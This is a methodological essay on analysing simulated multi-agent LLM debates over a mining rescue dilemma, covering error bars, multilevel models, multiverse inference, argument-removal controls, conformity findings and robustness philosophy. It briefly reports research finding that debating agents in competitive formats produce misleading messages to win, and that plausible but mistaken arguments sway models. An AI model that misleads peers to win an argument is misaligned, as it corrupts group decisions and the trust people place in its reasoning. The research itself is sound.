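Miller (2024) set out the method for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when a model answers the same question repeatedly. With three verdicts per debate, the increase can't exceed a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Counting each agent's ballot as a separate result would be a worse mistake, because a panel has five or seven agents who all read the same speeches.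 *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) avoids this by treating each complete simulation as one observation, with 30 simulations per condition.

The choice of unit can change a conclusion. On the equal panel, the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest speaking orders could easily be chance, but a standard chi-squared test that treats all 720 verdicts as independent gives *p* = 0.003 for the differences between orders. If the three rules always agree, the panel has only 240 independent results and the correct figure is *p* = 0.20. If they disagree in a tenth of debates, it is about 0.11.

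The usual formula for the standard error also breaks down when there are few debates. If prevention wins all five debates in a setup, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the next debate were certain to end the same way. An exact 95% interval for the win rate is 48% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent results follow a bell curve) when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The usual formula works reasonably well for the contractualist-heavy panel, which has 240 debates. If the rules always agree, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 40% is clearly below half.

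### What the error bar covers

The standard error of 1.6 points would be right if the 720 debates were a random sample from the multiverse. But the analyst ran exactly 240 debates with each panel, so the mix of panels doesn't vary by chance. If someone reran the same 144 setups with new seeds, the standard error would be at most 1.3 points.

Neither figure covers the choice of wordings. Suppose prevention wins 65%, 72%, 78% and 85% of verdicts under the four sets of persona wordings. Wording then accounts for only 3% of the variance in verdicts. But an analyst who wants to generalise to other wordings that would have passed the same checks has only four observations. Their standard deviation is 8.5 points, which gives the average a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from roughly 61% to 89%. The analyst would need more wordings to narrow this interval, because more seeds would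 hardly change it.

Rohrer and colleagues similarly say that the usual formula in ordinary surveys gives at best a lower bound on the error, since it ignores problems such as measurement error and people who don't answer, but they still find it a useful baseline. They also expect multiverse analysis to lead eventually to some kind of multilevel model, in which results belong to groups and the groups vary.

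### Logistic models with random effects

A multilevel model for the mining case could take this form, where *p* is the chance that a verdict is for prevention:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*_seats + *b*_order + *b*_temperature + *b*_rule + *u*_wording + *u*_debate.

The left side is the log-odds. Each *b* is a fixed effect, estimated separately for every option. The *u* terms are random effects. The model treats the four wordings as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The debate term allows for correlation among the three verdicts from one debate. Analysts can add interactions as further terms.

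A model with a random effect for each setup can combine information across setups. If prevention wins five of five debates in one setup but 75% in similar ones, the model will estimate a rate between 75% and 100% for that setup. It can also handle unequal numbers of repeats and missing verdicts, which complicate the simple variance calculation.

An interaction can appear in percentage points but not in log-odds. Suppose a speaking order lowers the log-odds of choosing prevention by 0.6 on every panel. A panel that chose prevention 95% of the time would then choose it 91% of the time, and one that chose it 40% of the time would choose it 27% of the time. Speaking order seems to matter about three times as much on the second panel in percentage points, but there is no interaction in log-odds. Both scales are valid, but a region that wants to know how often the verdict would change needs percentages,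 so an analyst who fits a log-odds model should convert its estimates to percentages.

The model's weak point is the number of groups, because four wordings are too few to estimate how much wordings in general vary. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, tested models of this kind on simulated yes-or-no data from 20, 30 or 40 groups. When there was no real effect, the false positive rate was substantially above the intended 5%, even after a correction for testing many specifications. The rate was highest with few groups, and when the setting of interest was the same for everyone in a group. They also point out that analysts must choose which effects may vary between groups, and that several choices are usually defensible, so using the model creates another small multiverse.

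With four wordings, it is safer to treat wording as a fixed effect and state that the results apply to those four. The random effect for debates is less of a concern because there are 720 debates. Analysts who want to avoid the model can use a bootstrap instead. They repeatedly resample debates with replacement within each setup, keeping each debate's three verdicts together, and recalculate the survival rate each time. With five debates per setup, the bootstrap also understates luck by a fifth, so the result needs the same correction.

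### Testing one effect under several rules

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether letting the care ethicist speak first changes the verdict. The analyst can use the stored ballots to test this under each of the three aggregation rules. Reporting only the test with the lowest p-value would be the selective reporting that multiverse analysis is supposed to prevent.

*Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) offers a correction. The method calculates how much each debate contributes to the apparent effect. If speaking order makes no difference, a contribution could just as well have had the opposite sign. The method therefore flips the signs at random and recalculates the effect, many times over, to estimate how large an effect chance can produce. It flips a debate's contributions under all three rules together, which preserves the dependence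 between the rules' results.

To correct for choosing among the three rules, the method compares each observed effect with the largest of the three rules' effects in each round of flips. If the rules nearly always agree, the largest effect is hardly bigger than the others, so the correction barely raises the threshold for significance. The simpler Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.017 for each of the three tests, however similar they were.

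The analyst gets three results that a survival rate doesn't provide:

- a single p-value for whether the effect exists under at least one rule;
- a corrected p-value for each rule, which remains valid if the analyst picks a rule after seeing the results;
- a lower limit on the number of rules under which the effect exists.

Girardi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a survey of 2,268 Italians about a future COVID-19 vaccine. They compared willingness to be vaccinated before, during and after the 2020 lockdown, using 81 models that differed in how they adjusted for age, perceived risk, doubts about vaccines and local deprivation. All 81 showed a difference between before and after lockdown, and none showed one between before and during. Between during and after, 29 models (36%) showed a difference. These included all 27 models that assumed willingness changes with age in a straight line,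 but only 2 of the other 54. Girardi and colleagues suspect that a poor adjustment for age created the difference. As with the three panels in the mining case, knowing which choices lay behind the 36% was more useful than the percentage.

The correction can make a large difference. Vesely and Andreella extended the method to grouped data and applied it to disability among 5,325 older Italians, using 48 models. Before correction, long-term illness had a significant effect in 33% of the models and financial difficulty in 50%. After correction, neither was significant in any model, while age remained significant in all 48 and sex in 71%.

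Girardi and colleagues show that the bootstrap test in specification-curve analysis doesn't work for yes-or-no results, so debates need a different method. The test creates comparison data by subtracting the estimated effect from each result. For yes-or-no data it does this in log-odds, but the log-odds of a single "no" are minus infinity, and subtracting any number leaves them unchanged. The comparison data therefore still contain the effect. The shuffling version of the test avoids this problem, but according to Girardi and colleagues it is valid only when the design is fully balanced. The mining grid is balanced, so an analyst can shuffle whole debates. If refusals or unreadable ballots leave gaps in the grid, sign-flipping is the better choice.

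The method requires the analyst to fix the set of specifications in advance. Adding specifications that are unlikely to detect anything makes real effects harder to find. Every model must also adjust properly for other influences. When Girardi and colleagues left out two of these influences in a simulation, the false positive rate rose from 5% to more than 30%. Such omissions are less of a problem in a grid, where the analyst assigns every setting, than in a survey.

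The original method also assumes independent observations. Grouping debates by wording and using Vesely and Andreella's extension wouldn't help much, because four groups allow only 16 ways to flip the signs. Reversing all four signs gives an effect of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Each debate also belongs to both a wording and a speaking order, and Vesely and Andreella leave such crossed groupings to future work.

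### Why 75% is not the chance of being right

A survival rate of 75% doesn't mean that prevention has a 75% chance of being the right choice. Hall and colleagues call this kind of misreading an "illusion of probability" and think histograms and similar plots encourage it. They reject it because the specifications aren't a random sample of all reasonable ones and aren't independent of each other.

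To use a debate verdict as evidence, a reader also needs to know how often the debates would end in prevention if prevention were wrong. Suppose the base model favours prevention so strongly that prevention would win 75% of verdicts whichever option was right. That result should then not change the reader's opinion. If prevention would win only 25% of verdicts when rescue was right, the same 75% result would be evidence for prevention. Nobody can measure these rates for the mining case, because that would require similar dilemmas with agreed answers.

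Hall and colleagues prefer the possibilistic reading, but for debates it must account for random variation between repeats. One "rescue" among five repeats may be due only to an unusual seed, and with enough repeats almost every specification would produce both verdicts. This variation has a real probability because a computer draws the words at random, so it makes sense to say, for example, that the next debate in a given setup has an 80% chance of ending in prevention.

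No such process draws the seat allocation. An analyst can therefore average over seeds but report a range over allocations, with prevention winning between 40% and 95% of verdicts depending on the panel. For plots of this kind, Hall and colleagues suggest probability boxes, which show a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

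## Testing whether the arguments changed the verdict

Suppose the base model favours prevention so strongly that all five agents vote for it whatever anyone says. Prevention then wins under every speaking order, persona wording and seed, and would still win if the analyst deleted every speech. Its survival rate is 100%, but the rate would also be 100% if good arguments won the agents over every time. Jang and colleagues' rerun with agents that couldn't read one another suggests that this is a practical concern.

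To measure how the arguments affected the verdict, the analyst has to run more debates with the arguments removed or altered and everything else unchanged. Several such controls exist, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Votes before the debate

The easiest control to run is a private ballot before the first speech. If prevention wins 88% of the early ballots and 90% of the final ones, most panels had already reached their final verdict before the debate began.

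Agents also change their answers just because someone asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to five GPT-4o agents and kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered these questions again under three conditions.

| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
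| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% |
| Its peers' answers | 46.9% |
| Its peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Half the answers changed after the debate, but more than a third changed without any debate, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the debate's effect. The rate without debate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. On a separate set of science questions, 8.8% of answers changed after a prompt to answer again and 16.7% after a prompt to reconsider.

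The analyst therefore needs a matched group of agents that vote twice without debating. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses such a group throughout its experiments on 2,400 questions, a third of which concern values and moral judgment. In this "reflection condition," the same agents work on the same questions for the same number of rounds, but their prompts leave out the other agents' responses.

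An early ballot can also fix an agent's opinion before the debate starts. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* found that, on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, the probability Qwen3.8-27B gave to its chosen option rose from 46% to 93% once the prompt included its own stated answer. The paper attributes the jump to having stated an answer at all. *Beyond Sycophancy* gave each model a prompt stating that it had previously chosen a position it had not in fact preferred. GPT-4o then rated the planted position above its real preference in 91% of trials, compared with 17% when the prompt attributed the same position to another AI. In newer models, the gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points.

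With language models, the analyst can easily avoid this problem by taking the early ballot from copies of the agents that stay out of the debate, so the debaters have no earlier answer to defend.

### Off-topic text of equal length

For this control, the analyst replaces every speech with a text of the same length on another subject, such as library opening hours. The dilemma, personas, number of rounds and ballot stay the same. The agents still read a long transcript before voting, but it contains nothing about miners.

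Here are two invented cases for the equal panel, with 240 debates in each condition and a simple majority as the rule.

| | Prevention wins after debate | Prevention wins after off-topic text | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 90% | 89% | 1 point | 2.8 points |
| Second case | 90% | 56% | 34 points | 3.7 points |

The standard error of the difference is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/240 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/240), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares.

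In the first case, the arguments have no visible effect. The 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to 6.5 points, so a small effect remains possible, but the analyst would need about 7,500 debates per condition to reduce the standard error to half a point. Arguments for prevention also have little room to show an effect, because they can add at most 11 points to 89%. Real effects could also cancel out in the average, for example if the arguments help prevention under two persona wordings and hurt it under the other two. The analyst should therefore compare the conditions within each wording before concluding that the arguments made no difference.

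In the second case, the panel is close to evenly split without the speeches, and the debate adds 34 points, with an interval of roughly 27 to 41. Prevention has the same 90% survival rate in both cases, so repeating the ordinary debate would never distinguish them.

In the first case, the agents may still have had reasons for their votes. Any capable model can work out that three deaths are worse than one, and an agent may vote for prevention on that ground before anyone mentions it. The control measures what the exchange of arguments added. When all the agents share the same prompt and knowledge, they may have little to tell one another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* gives this explanation for why agents rarely changed position in its own debates.

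Off-topic text removes both the arguments and any indication of how the other agents intend to vote. To separate the two effects, the analyst can add a condition in which each speech is a single line, such as "I favour prevention", followed by neutral filler. If prevention wins 80% of those debates in the second case, knowing the others' positions accounts for 24 of the 34 points, and their reasons add the other 10. Batra and colleagues similarly varied whether messages contained the peer's answer, the peer's reasoning, both or neither, and found that the relative influence of the answer and the reasoning differed between models.

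The choice of off-topic text matters because the text may still affect the agents' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten copies of one small model on hard arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after debating, 61.0% after revising its answers alone, and 63.2% after reading its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that the unrelated reasoning may have passed on useful arithmetic. Similarly, a speech about another moral dilemma could remind the agents to count lives, which would make the control too similar to the debate.

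Batra and colleagues found that irrelevant text can also disrupt an agent. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading their peers. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% for changes made in the reflection condition. Inserting a repeated neutral sentence before the forced answer left this 43-point gap about the same, but inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank it to under 5 points. An analyst should therefore run the off-topic control with both kinds of text, and be suspicious if the results differ.

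### Removing the strongest argument

If the off-topic control shows an effect, the analyst will want to know which argument produced it. In the mining case, the obvious candidate is that prevention saves three people while rescue saves one. The analyst runs each debate until an agent makes this argument, replaces it in the transcript with neutral text and lets the debate continue. A large fall in prevention's share would mean many of its wins depended on the argument.

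Another agent may make the same argument a round later, so someone has to screen every later speech for it. It would be simpler to forbid the consequentialist from mentioning numbers, but that would also change the persona.

A small fall is harder to interpret. Suppose prevention wins whenever the agents hear either that it saves more people or that unidentified miners have an equal claim to protection. Removing either argument alone then changes nothing, but removing both would change the verdict. *ARGORA* (2026) represents a debate as a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. It can search for a single argument whose removal would have changed the decision, though there may not be one. The search recalculates the strength of the arguments within the graph, so it shows how the system's scoring formula responds to the removal. The analyst has to rerun the agents to learn what they would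 have done. Four main arguments can be kept or removed in 16 combinations, which requires 3,840 debates at 240 per combination.

Choosing which argument to remove can also bias the result. An analyst who removes ten arguments in turn and reports the largest effect will usually overstate it, because the largest estimate is partly due to chance. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the debates to pick the argument and the other half to measure its effect, or by having people who haven't seen the votes choose it in advance.

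### Exchanging arguments between the sides

An argument may succeed because of who makes it. To test this, the analyst swaps the speakers' names in the transcript, so that the care ethicist appears to argue for prevention and the consequentialist for rescue. New agents then read the altered transcript and vote. If their votes follow the text, they are responding to the content, and if their votes follow the names, they are deferring to a speaker.

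Batra and colleagues showed models identical text under different labels, and its influence changed substantially depending on whether the label named the model itself or another agent as the author. In all three of their models, a stated record of past accuracy affected answers more than a professional title did. There is no agreed way to establish such a record in a moral debate, so a persona that describes an agent as usually right could give that agent influence that nothing in the debate justifies.

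The speeches should stay in place when the names are exchanged, since their position in the transcript can affect the vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates in which the researchers swap the two sides' arguments in each round to offset judges' position bias. For the mining case, the analyst can vary the names and the order of the speeches independently, which gives four versions of every transcript.

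Swapping the speeches can give misleading results because they no longer suit their speakers. A care ethicist who argues from the number of deaths may persuade the others because it seems to argue against its own side, or may seem confused and fail to persuade them. Rewriting the speech in the care ethicist's voice would solve this but change the text being tested.

A stricter version of the test swaps the two sides' reasons but keeps their conclusions, producing speeches such as "Prevention would save three lives, so the region should rescue the miner." Agents that move towards rescue after reading this are responding to the conclusion or to the appearance of an argument.

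### Fresh agents and no speaker labels

Agents that took part in a debate may keep defending what they said, so the analyst can give the speeches to fresh agents with the same personas, after removing every name and vote and shuffling the order. If prevention wins 90% of the fresh agents' ballots, compared with 56% after off-topic text, the written arguments are enough to produce the verdict. If it wins only 60%, most of the debate's 34-point effect came from the live exchange, for example from speaking order or pressure to agree.

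Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured what speaker labels do on factual questions. Each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one peer. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). According to their model of the process,

conformity − obstinacy = [(*a*_peer − *a*_own) + (*w*_peer − *w*_own)] / *A*.

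Here *a* is the agent's prior support for each answer, *w* is the weight it gives to an answer because of the label, and *A* is the total support after the update. If all agents are copies of the same model, the difference in prior support averages to zero, so any average gap comes from the labels. For Qwen2.5-32B on a general knowledge test, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them. Most models leaned towards the peer, but Mistral 7B leaned towards itself on school mathematics.

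Even with names removed, the fresh agents can still follow the majority if three speeches favour prevention and two favour rescue. The analyst can show them the same number of speeches from each side, but this no longer reproduces the balance of the original debate. Later speeches also reflect how the debate went. For example, a care ethicist that conceded in the second round makes no case for rescue in the third. Using only first-round speeches avoids this problem in a synchronous debate, because each agent writes its first speech without seeing the others'.

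Fresh agents also share the old agents' base model and its tendency to favor certain verdicts, so their votes mean little without a comparison group of fresh agents that read off-topic text.

### Does debate do more than voting?

Researchers have studied a related question for years, whether debate improves models' factual answers. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate systems with simpler methods such as self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. Debate did not reliably do better, and it was more sensitive to its settings. Tuning those settings, such as how readily the agents agreed with one another, improved some systems considerably.

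*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Five copies of a model answered each question independently and then debated it, and the researchers compared the majority answers before and after debate. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, using the best of the nine debate setups for each model.

| Model | One agent | Best debate setup | Vote without debate |
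|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single agent, but a vote among independent answers usually did better still. In one exception, the agents had personas such as a doctor and a psychologist, and the best debate setup scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li explain the pattern with a model related to Pólya's urn. For example, an agent's opinion might be an urn with six balls for prevention and four for rescue, so the agent votes for prevention with a probability of 60%. In each round, the agent looks at five votes, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If the other agents have the same urn, it will on average add three balls for prevention and two for rescue, which gives nine out of 15, or 60% again. In a particular debate, four of the votes might be for prevention,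 which would raise the agent's support to 67%. In another, only two might be, which would lower it to 53%. These movements cancel out over many debates. They prove that if the votes each agent sees come from agents whose average belief equals its own, their model of debate is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

The agents in this model respond only to how many peers gave each answer. Because the model contains no arguments, the proof can't show that arguments have no effect. The model describes what a debate would look like if the agents ignored one another's reasons, and the flat accuracy that Choi, Zhu and Li observed from round to round fits that description.

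Later work looks for debates that depart from the urn model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the model predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of voting under the same protocol. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents report their confidence, and tend to be more confident when they are right, correct answers add more balls to the urn and the group drifts towards the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift for agents trained to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the urn model alongside a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove from different assumptions that debate can beat the initial majority vote. These results suggest that debate helps when agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, and adds little when they only count how many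 agents support each answer.

The urn also gives the analyst of a moral debate a baseline. If the five agents react only to one another's votes, the average share of ballots for prevention should stay where it began, but the panel's verdict can still change. When five agents each vote for prevention with a probability of 60% and decide independently, prevention wins a majority 68% of the time. If they copy one another until all five always vote alike, and the average stays at 60%, prevention wins only 60% of the time. This eight-point drop happens without any argument having an effect, so the analyst should compare the individual ballots as well as the verdicts.

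### Conformity and stubbornness

Tests with factual questions give plenty of evidence that agents follow one another. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents shown only what their peers had chosen switched to a peer's answer in 29% of the cases where they kept their own answer without peers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic test, an average of 83.5% of Qwen2.5-7B agents agreed with the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone, even though the debating teams were less accurate. Batra and colleagues found that debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more often than reflection did. In longer debates, their three agents together ended up providing about as much information as a single independent voter.

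*Silent Dissent* showed that agents that give in aren't necessarily persuaded. In two Qwen models, the researchers restored the original answer by adding the representation of its supporting premise to the model's activations. The same intervention failed in a Gemma model, so the premise may remain readable without being able to control the answer.

Results on opinion questions have been very different. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, pairs and trios of recent models debated the 50 survey questions, and agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. When one agent was privately instructed to oppose the other's central conclusion, the share of replies that reported leaning towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the agents being opposed changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

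The arguments made Qwen3.8-27B less sure of its earlier position but didn't change its choice. It rated that position 6.76 out of 7 after neutral filler and 5.54 after the forced opposition. A ballot that asks for credences might detect this change, which a two-option ballot would miss. Inkling, the other model whose probabilities were available, barely moved on either measure.

The difference probably has several causes. Many of the factual experiments used small or older models on questions they often got wrong, whereas the opinion study used newer models on questions without a correct answer. The agents in the opinion study also had no moral theory to represent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that revision rates in moral debates differed greatly between models. If the opinion results carry over to the mining case, a debate between recent models would look more like the first invented case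 than the second.

### Causing a verdict and justifying it

The controls test whether an argument caused a verdict, meaning that the panel would have decided differently without it. An argument justifies a verdict if its premises are true and support the conclusion well enough. An argument can do one without the other. For example, if an agent falsely claims that the engineers have withdrawn their estimate, and this makes the panel switch to rescue, the claim caused the verdict but does nothing to justify it. In the first invented case, the fact that prevention saves more lives may be an excellent reason for the verdict even though hearing it changed nobody's vote.

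Bad reasoning can persuade models. Hao and colleagues gave an agent a question, a correct earlier answer and a message from one peer that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often the agent then adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
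| With general remarks that don't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but mistaken argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. The messages also got longer from row to row. Still, a plausible but mistaken argument was the most effective message for every model. Even irrelevant remarks made GPT-4o give way more often, though they made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more resistant.

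A debate's instructions can encourage bad arguments. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that agents told to defend opposing sides in a competitive format produce misleading messages to win, and that agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their collaborative format, which rewards informative and truthful messages, did better on tasks such as finding errors. Moral debates with assigned personas resemble the competitive format, since each agent has a position to defend.

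An agent's explanation of its vote is weak evidence of what caused the vote. In the three models in Batra and colleagues' interruption test, 65%, 52% and 49% of the answers that changed in debate were already fixed before the agent had written any reasoning. In those cases, the reasons in the agent's next speech probably elaborate a choice it had already made.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) proposes that in a good debate, changes of position should track the validity of the arguments, not how confident the speakers sound or how many agree. Validity is easy to check in logic puzzles because they have known answers. For the mining case, the analyst could have philosophers rate each speech without seeing the votes, then test whether the better speeches changed more votes. *Beyond Sycophancy* gives a reason to doubt that they would. On moral dilemmas, most of its models were less likely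 to adopt a position the further it lay from their own, and this changed little after the researchers adjusted for how clear and persuasive another model judged each argument to be.

A more direct test is to add a deliberately faulty speech. The analyst could write a speech for rescue arguing that the region has already paid the rescue team, so calling the team off would waste the money. The money is spent under either option, so it gives the region no reason to prefer rescue. If this speech changes as many votes as a sound argument of the same length, the agents are responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning, and the 34 points in the second case would be poor evidence that prevention deserved to win.

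Raters may disagree about whether a speech justifies its conclusion, particularly if they disagree about the trapped miner. They can more easily agree on whether it misstates the engineers' estimate, contradicts itself or cites money already spent as a reason, so the analyst can ask them about each fault separately and leave the overall judgement to the reader.

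## How much invariance is enough

On the equal panel in the mining case, prevention wins 90% of verdicts overall and at least 83% under every speaking order. Whether that is stable enough depends on what we can conclude when different setups agree. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly over mathematical models in biology, and much of what they say applies to simulated debates.

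### Agreement between flawed models

Every model of an ecosystem simplifies, so its predictions may reflect the simplifications rather than the biology. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins suggested comparing several models that simplify in different ways. If they give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

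Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates robustness with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. The cycles disappear if the modeller limits how many prey the environment can support, so they are not robust. The simplest model also predicts that a pesticide that kills both species makes prey relatively more common. The average number of predators per prey animal is *rb*/*m*, where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers *r* and raises *m*, so this ratio falls. The prediction also holds in the model with limited prey, and in one that limits how much each predator can eat.

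Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why agreement between methods should count as evidence. If each of *m* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is *pᵐ*. For three methods with a 20% chance of failure each, that is 0.8%. But the calculation does not hold if the methods share a flaw, as they did in one of Wimsatt's examples. Biologists had built a dozen models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups), and nearly all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found a strong effect in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, although some of the modellers were sympathetic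 to the idea of group selection.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's method in 1993. Weisberg summarises their argument as three cases: we know at least one of the models is true, we know all are false, or we don't know whether any is true. Agreement guarantees a true result only in the first case. Levins replied that robustness analysis doesn't replace observation, which guides the choice of models and later tests their predictions. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) thinks such replies miss the main difficulty, which is making sure the models are independent.

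The objection is more serious for debates than for ecology. Nobody knows of a setup that reliably gives the right moral answer, and no later observation will settle whether the region should have chosen prevention. Weisberg's solution is to state a robust result as a conditional. For the mining case, it might read, "If each of the five theories has one seat and this base model writes the speeches, prevention usually wins." The grid is good evidence for that conditional. The region still has to decide whether to accept that setup, and whether winning a debate of this kind is a reason to act.

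### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that we should ask whether each new test rules out an explanation that earlier tests could not, rather than whether the tests are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant's pollen, but other pollens moved too. Another possible explanation was a vital force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, since they were very similar and shared many possible sources of error, but each still counted because it ruled out a remaining explanation.

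On this account, a new test supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts the result will appear again and a rival explanation that hasn't been ruled out predicts it won't. For each setting in a multiverse, an analyst can therefore ask which rival explanation it could rule out.

| New test | Rival explanation of the verdict |
|---|---|
| New seeds | A lucky draw |
| Other speaking orders | The influence of whoever spoke first |
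| Reversed question on the ballot | A tendency to say "yes" or "no" |
| Another base model | A bias peculiar to the first model |
| Off-topic text instead of speeches | A lean that needs no arguments |

Repeating a debate a thousand times with one base model can almost completely rule out luck as the explanation for a consistent verdict, but it can't rule out the model's bias, which would produce the same verdict every time.

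Schupbach also derives how much more probable the hypothesis becomes. In the simplest case, where the test eliminates a rival that had probability *q* and every other explanation predicted the result, the hypothesis becomes 1/(1 − *q*) times as probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a probability of 50% to the explanation that prevention wins for reasons any competent model would recognise, 30% to a bias peculiar to this base model, and 20% to a bias that most models share. A second model then also chooses prevention. If the peculiar bias predicted that it wouldn't, the first explanation rises to 71%. More realistically, a model without that bias might still choose prevention half the time, in which case the first explanation rises only to 59%. The shared bias also becomes more probable, rising to 29% in the first case and 24% in the second, because it predicted the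 agreement just as well.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that the account works for most models. Brown's particles were part of the world, whereas agreement between models is a fact about the models. Even if prevention is right, that alone would not explain why simulated panels choose it. We would also have to assume that the panels are good at detecting what is right, which is what is in doubt. Lehtinen defends the modest position that robustness can strengthen a result's indirect links to evidence without making the result highly probable.

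Harris illustrates the problem with a murder investigation in which either everybody in a room saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Questioning a second person is then a waste of time, and so is rerunning debates with a base model that always favours prevention, because the second answer is bound to match the first.

In the other investigation, exactly one person in the room saw the murder, and nobody knows who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, that is good evidence, even though most of them are guessing or lying. Schupbach's account can't explain why, because it requires several of them to be witnesses. Seat allocations resemble this case, because at most one allocation can match the credences the theories deserve. If all three panels in the mining case had chosen prevention, a region confident that one of them had the right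 weights wouldn't have needed to know which. But rescue wins 60% of verdicts on the contractualist-heavy panel, so the region does need to know.

### How much does a second base model add?

Testing a second base model can rule out a bias peculiar to the first, but the test is less convincing if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no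 publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Statisticians can express such overlap as an effective number of independent models. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Three models count as three when their correlation is zero and as one when it is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, a second model raises the effective number of models from 1 to 1.28, and a third raises it to 1.41.

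*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Changing the prompt or the temperature left the effective number of independent votes between about 2.0 and 2.5. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same average accuracy. Models' forecasts overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

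| Task | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
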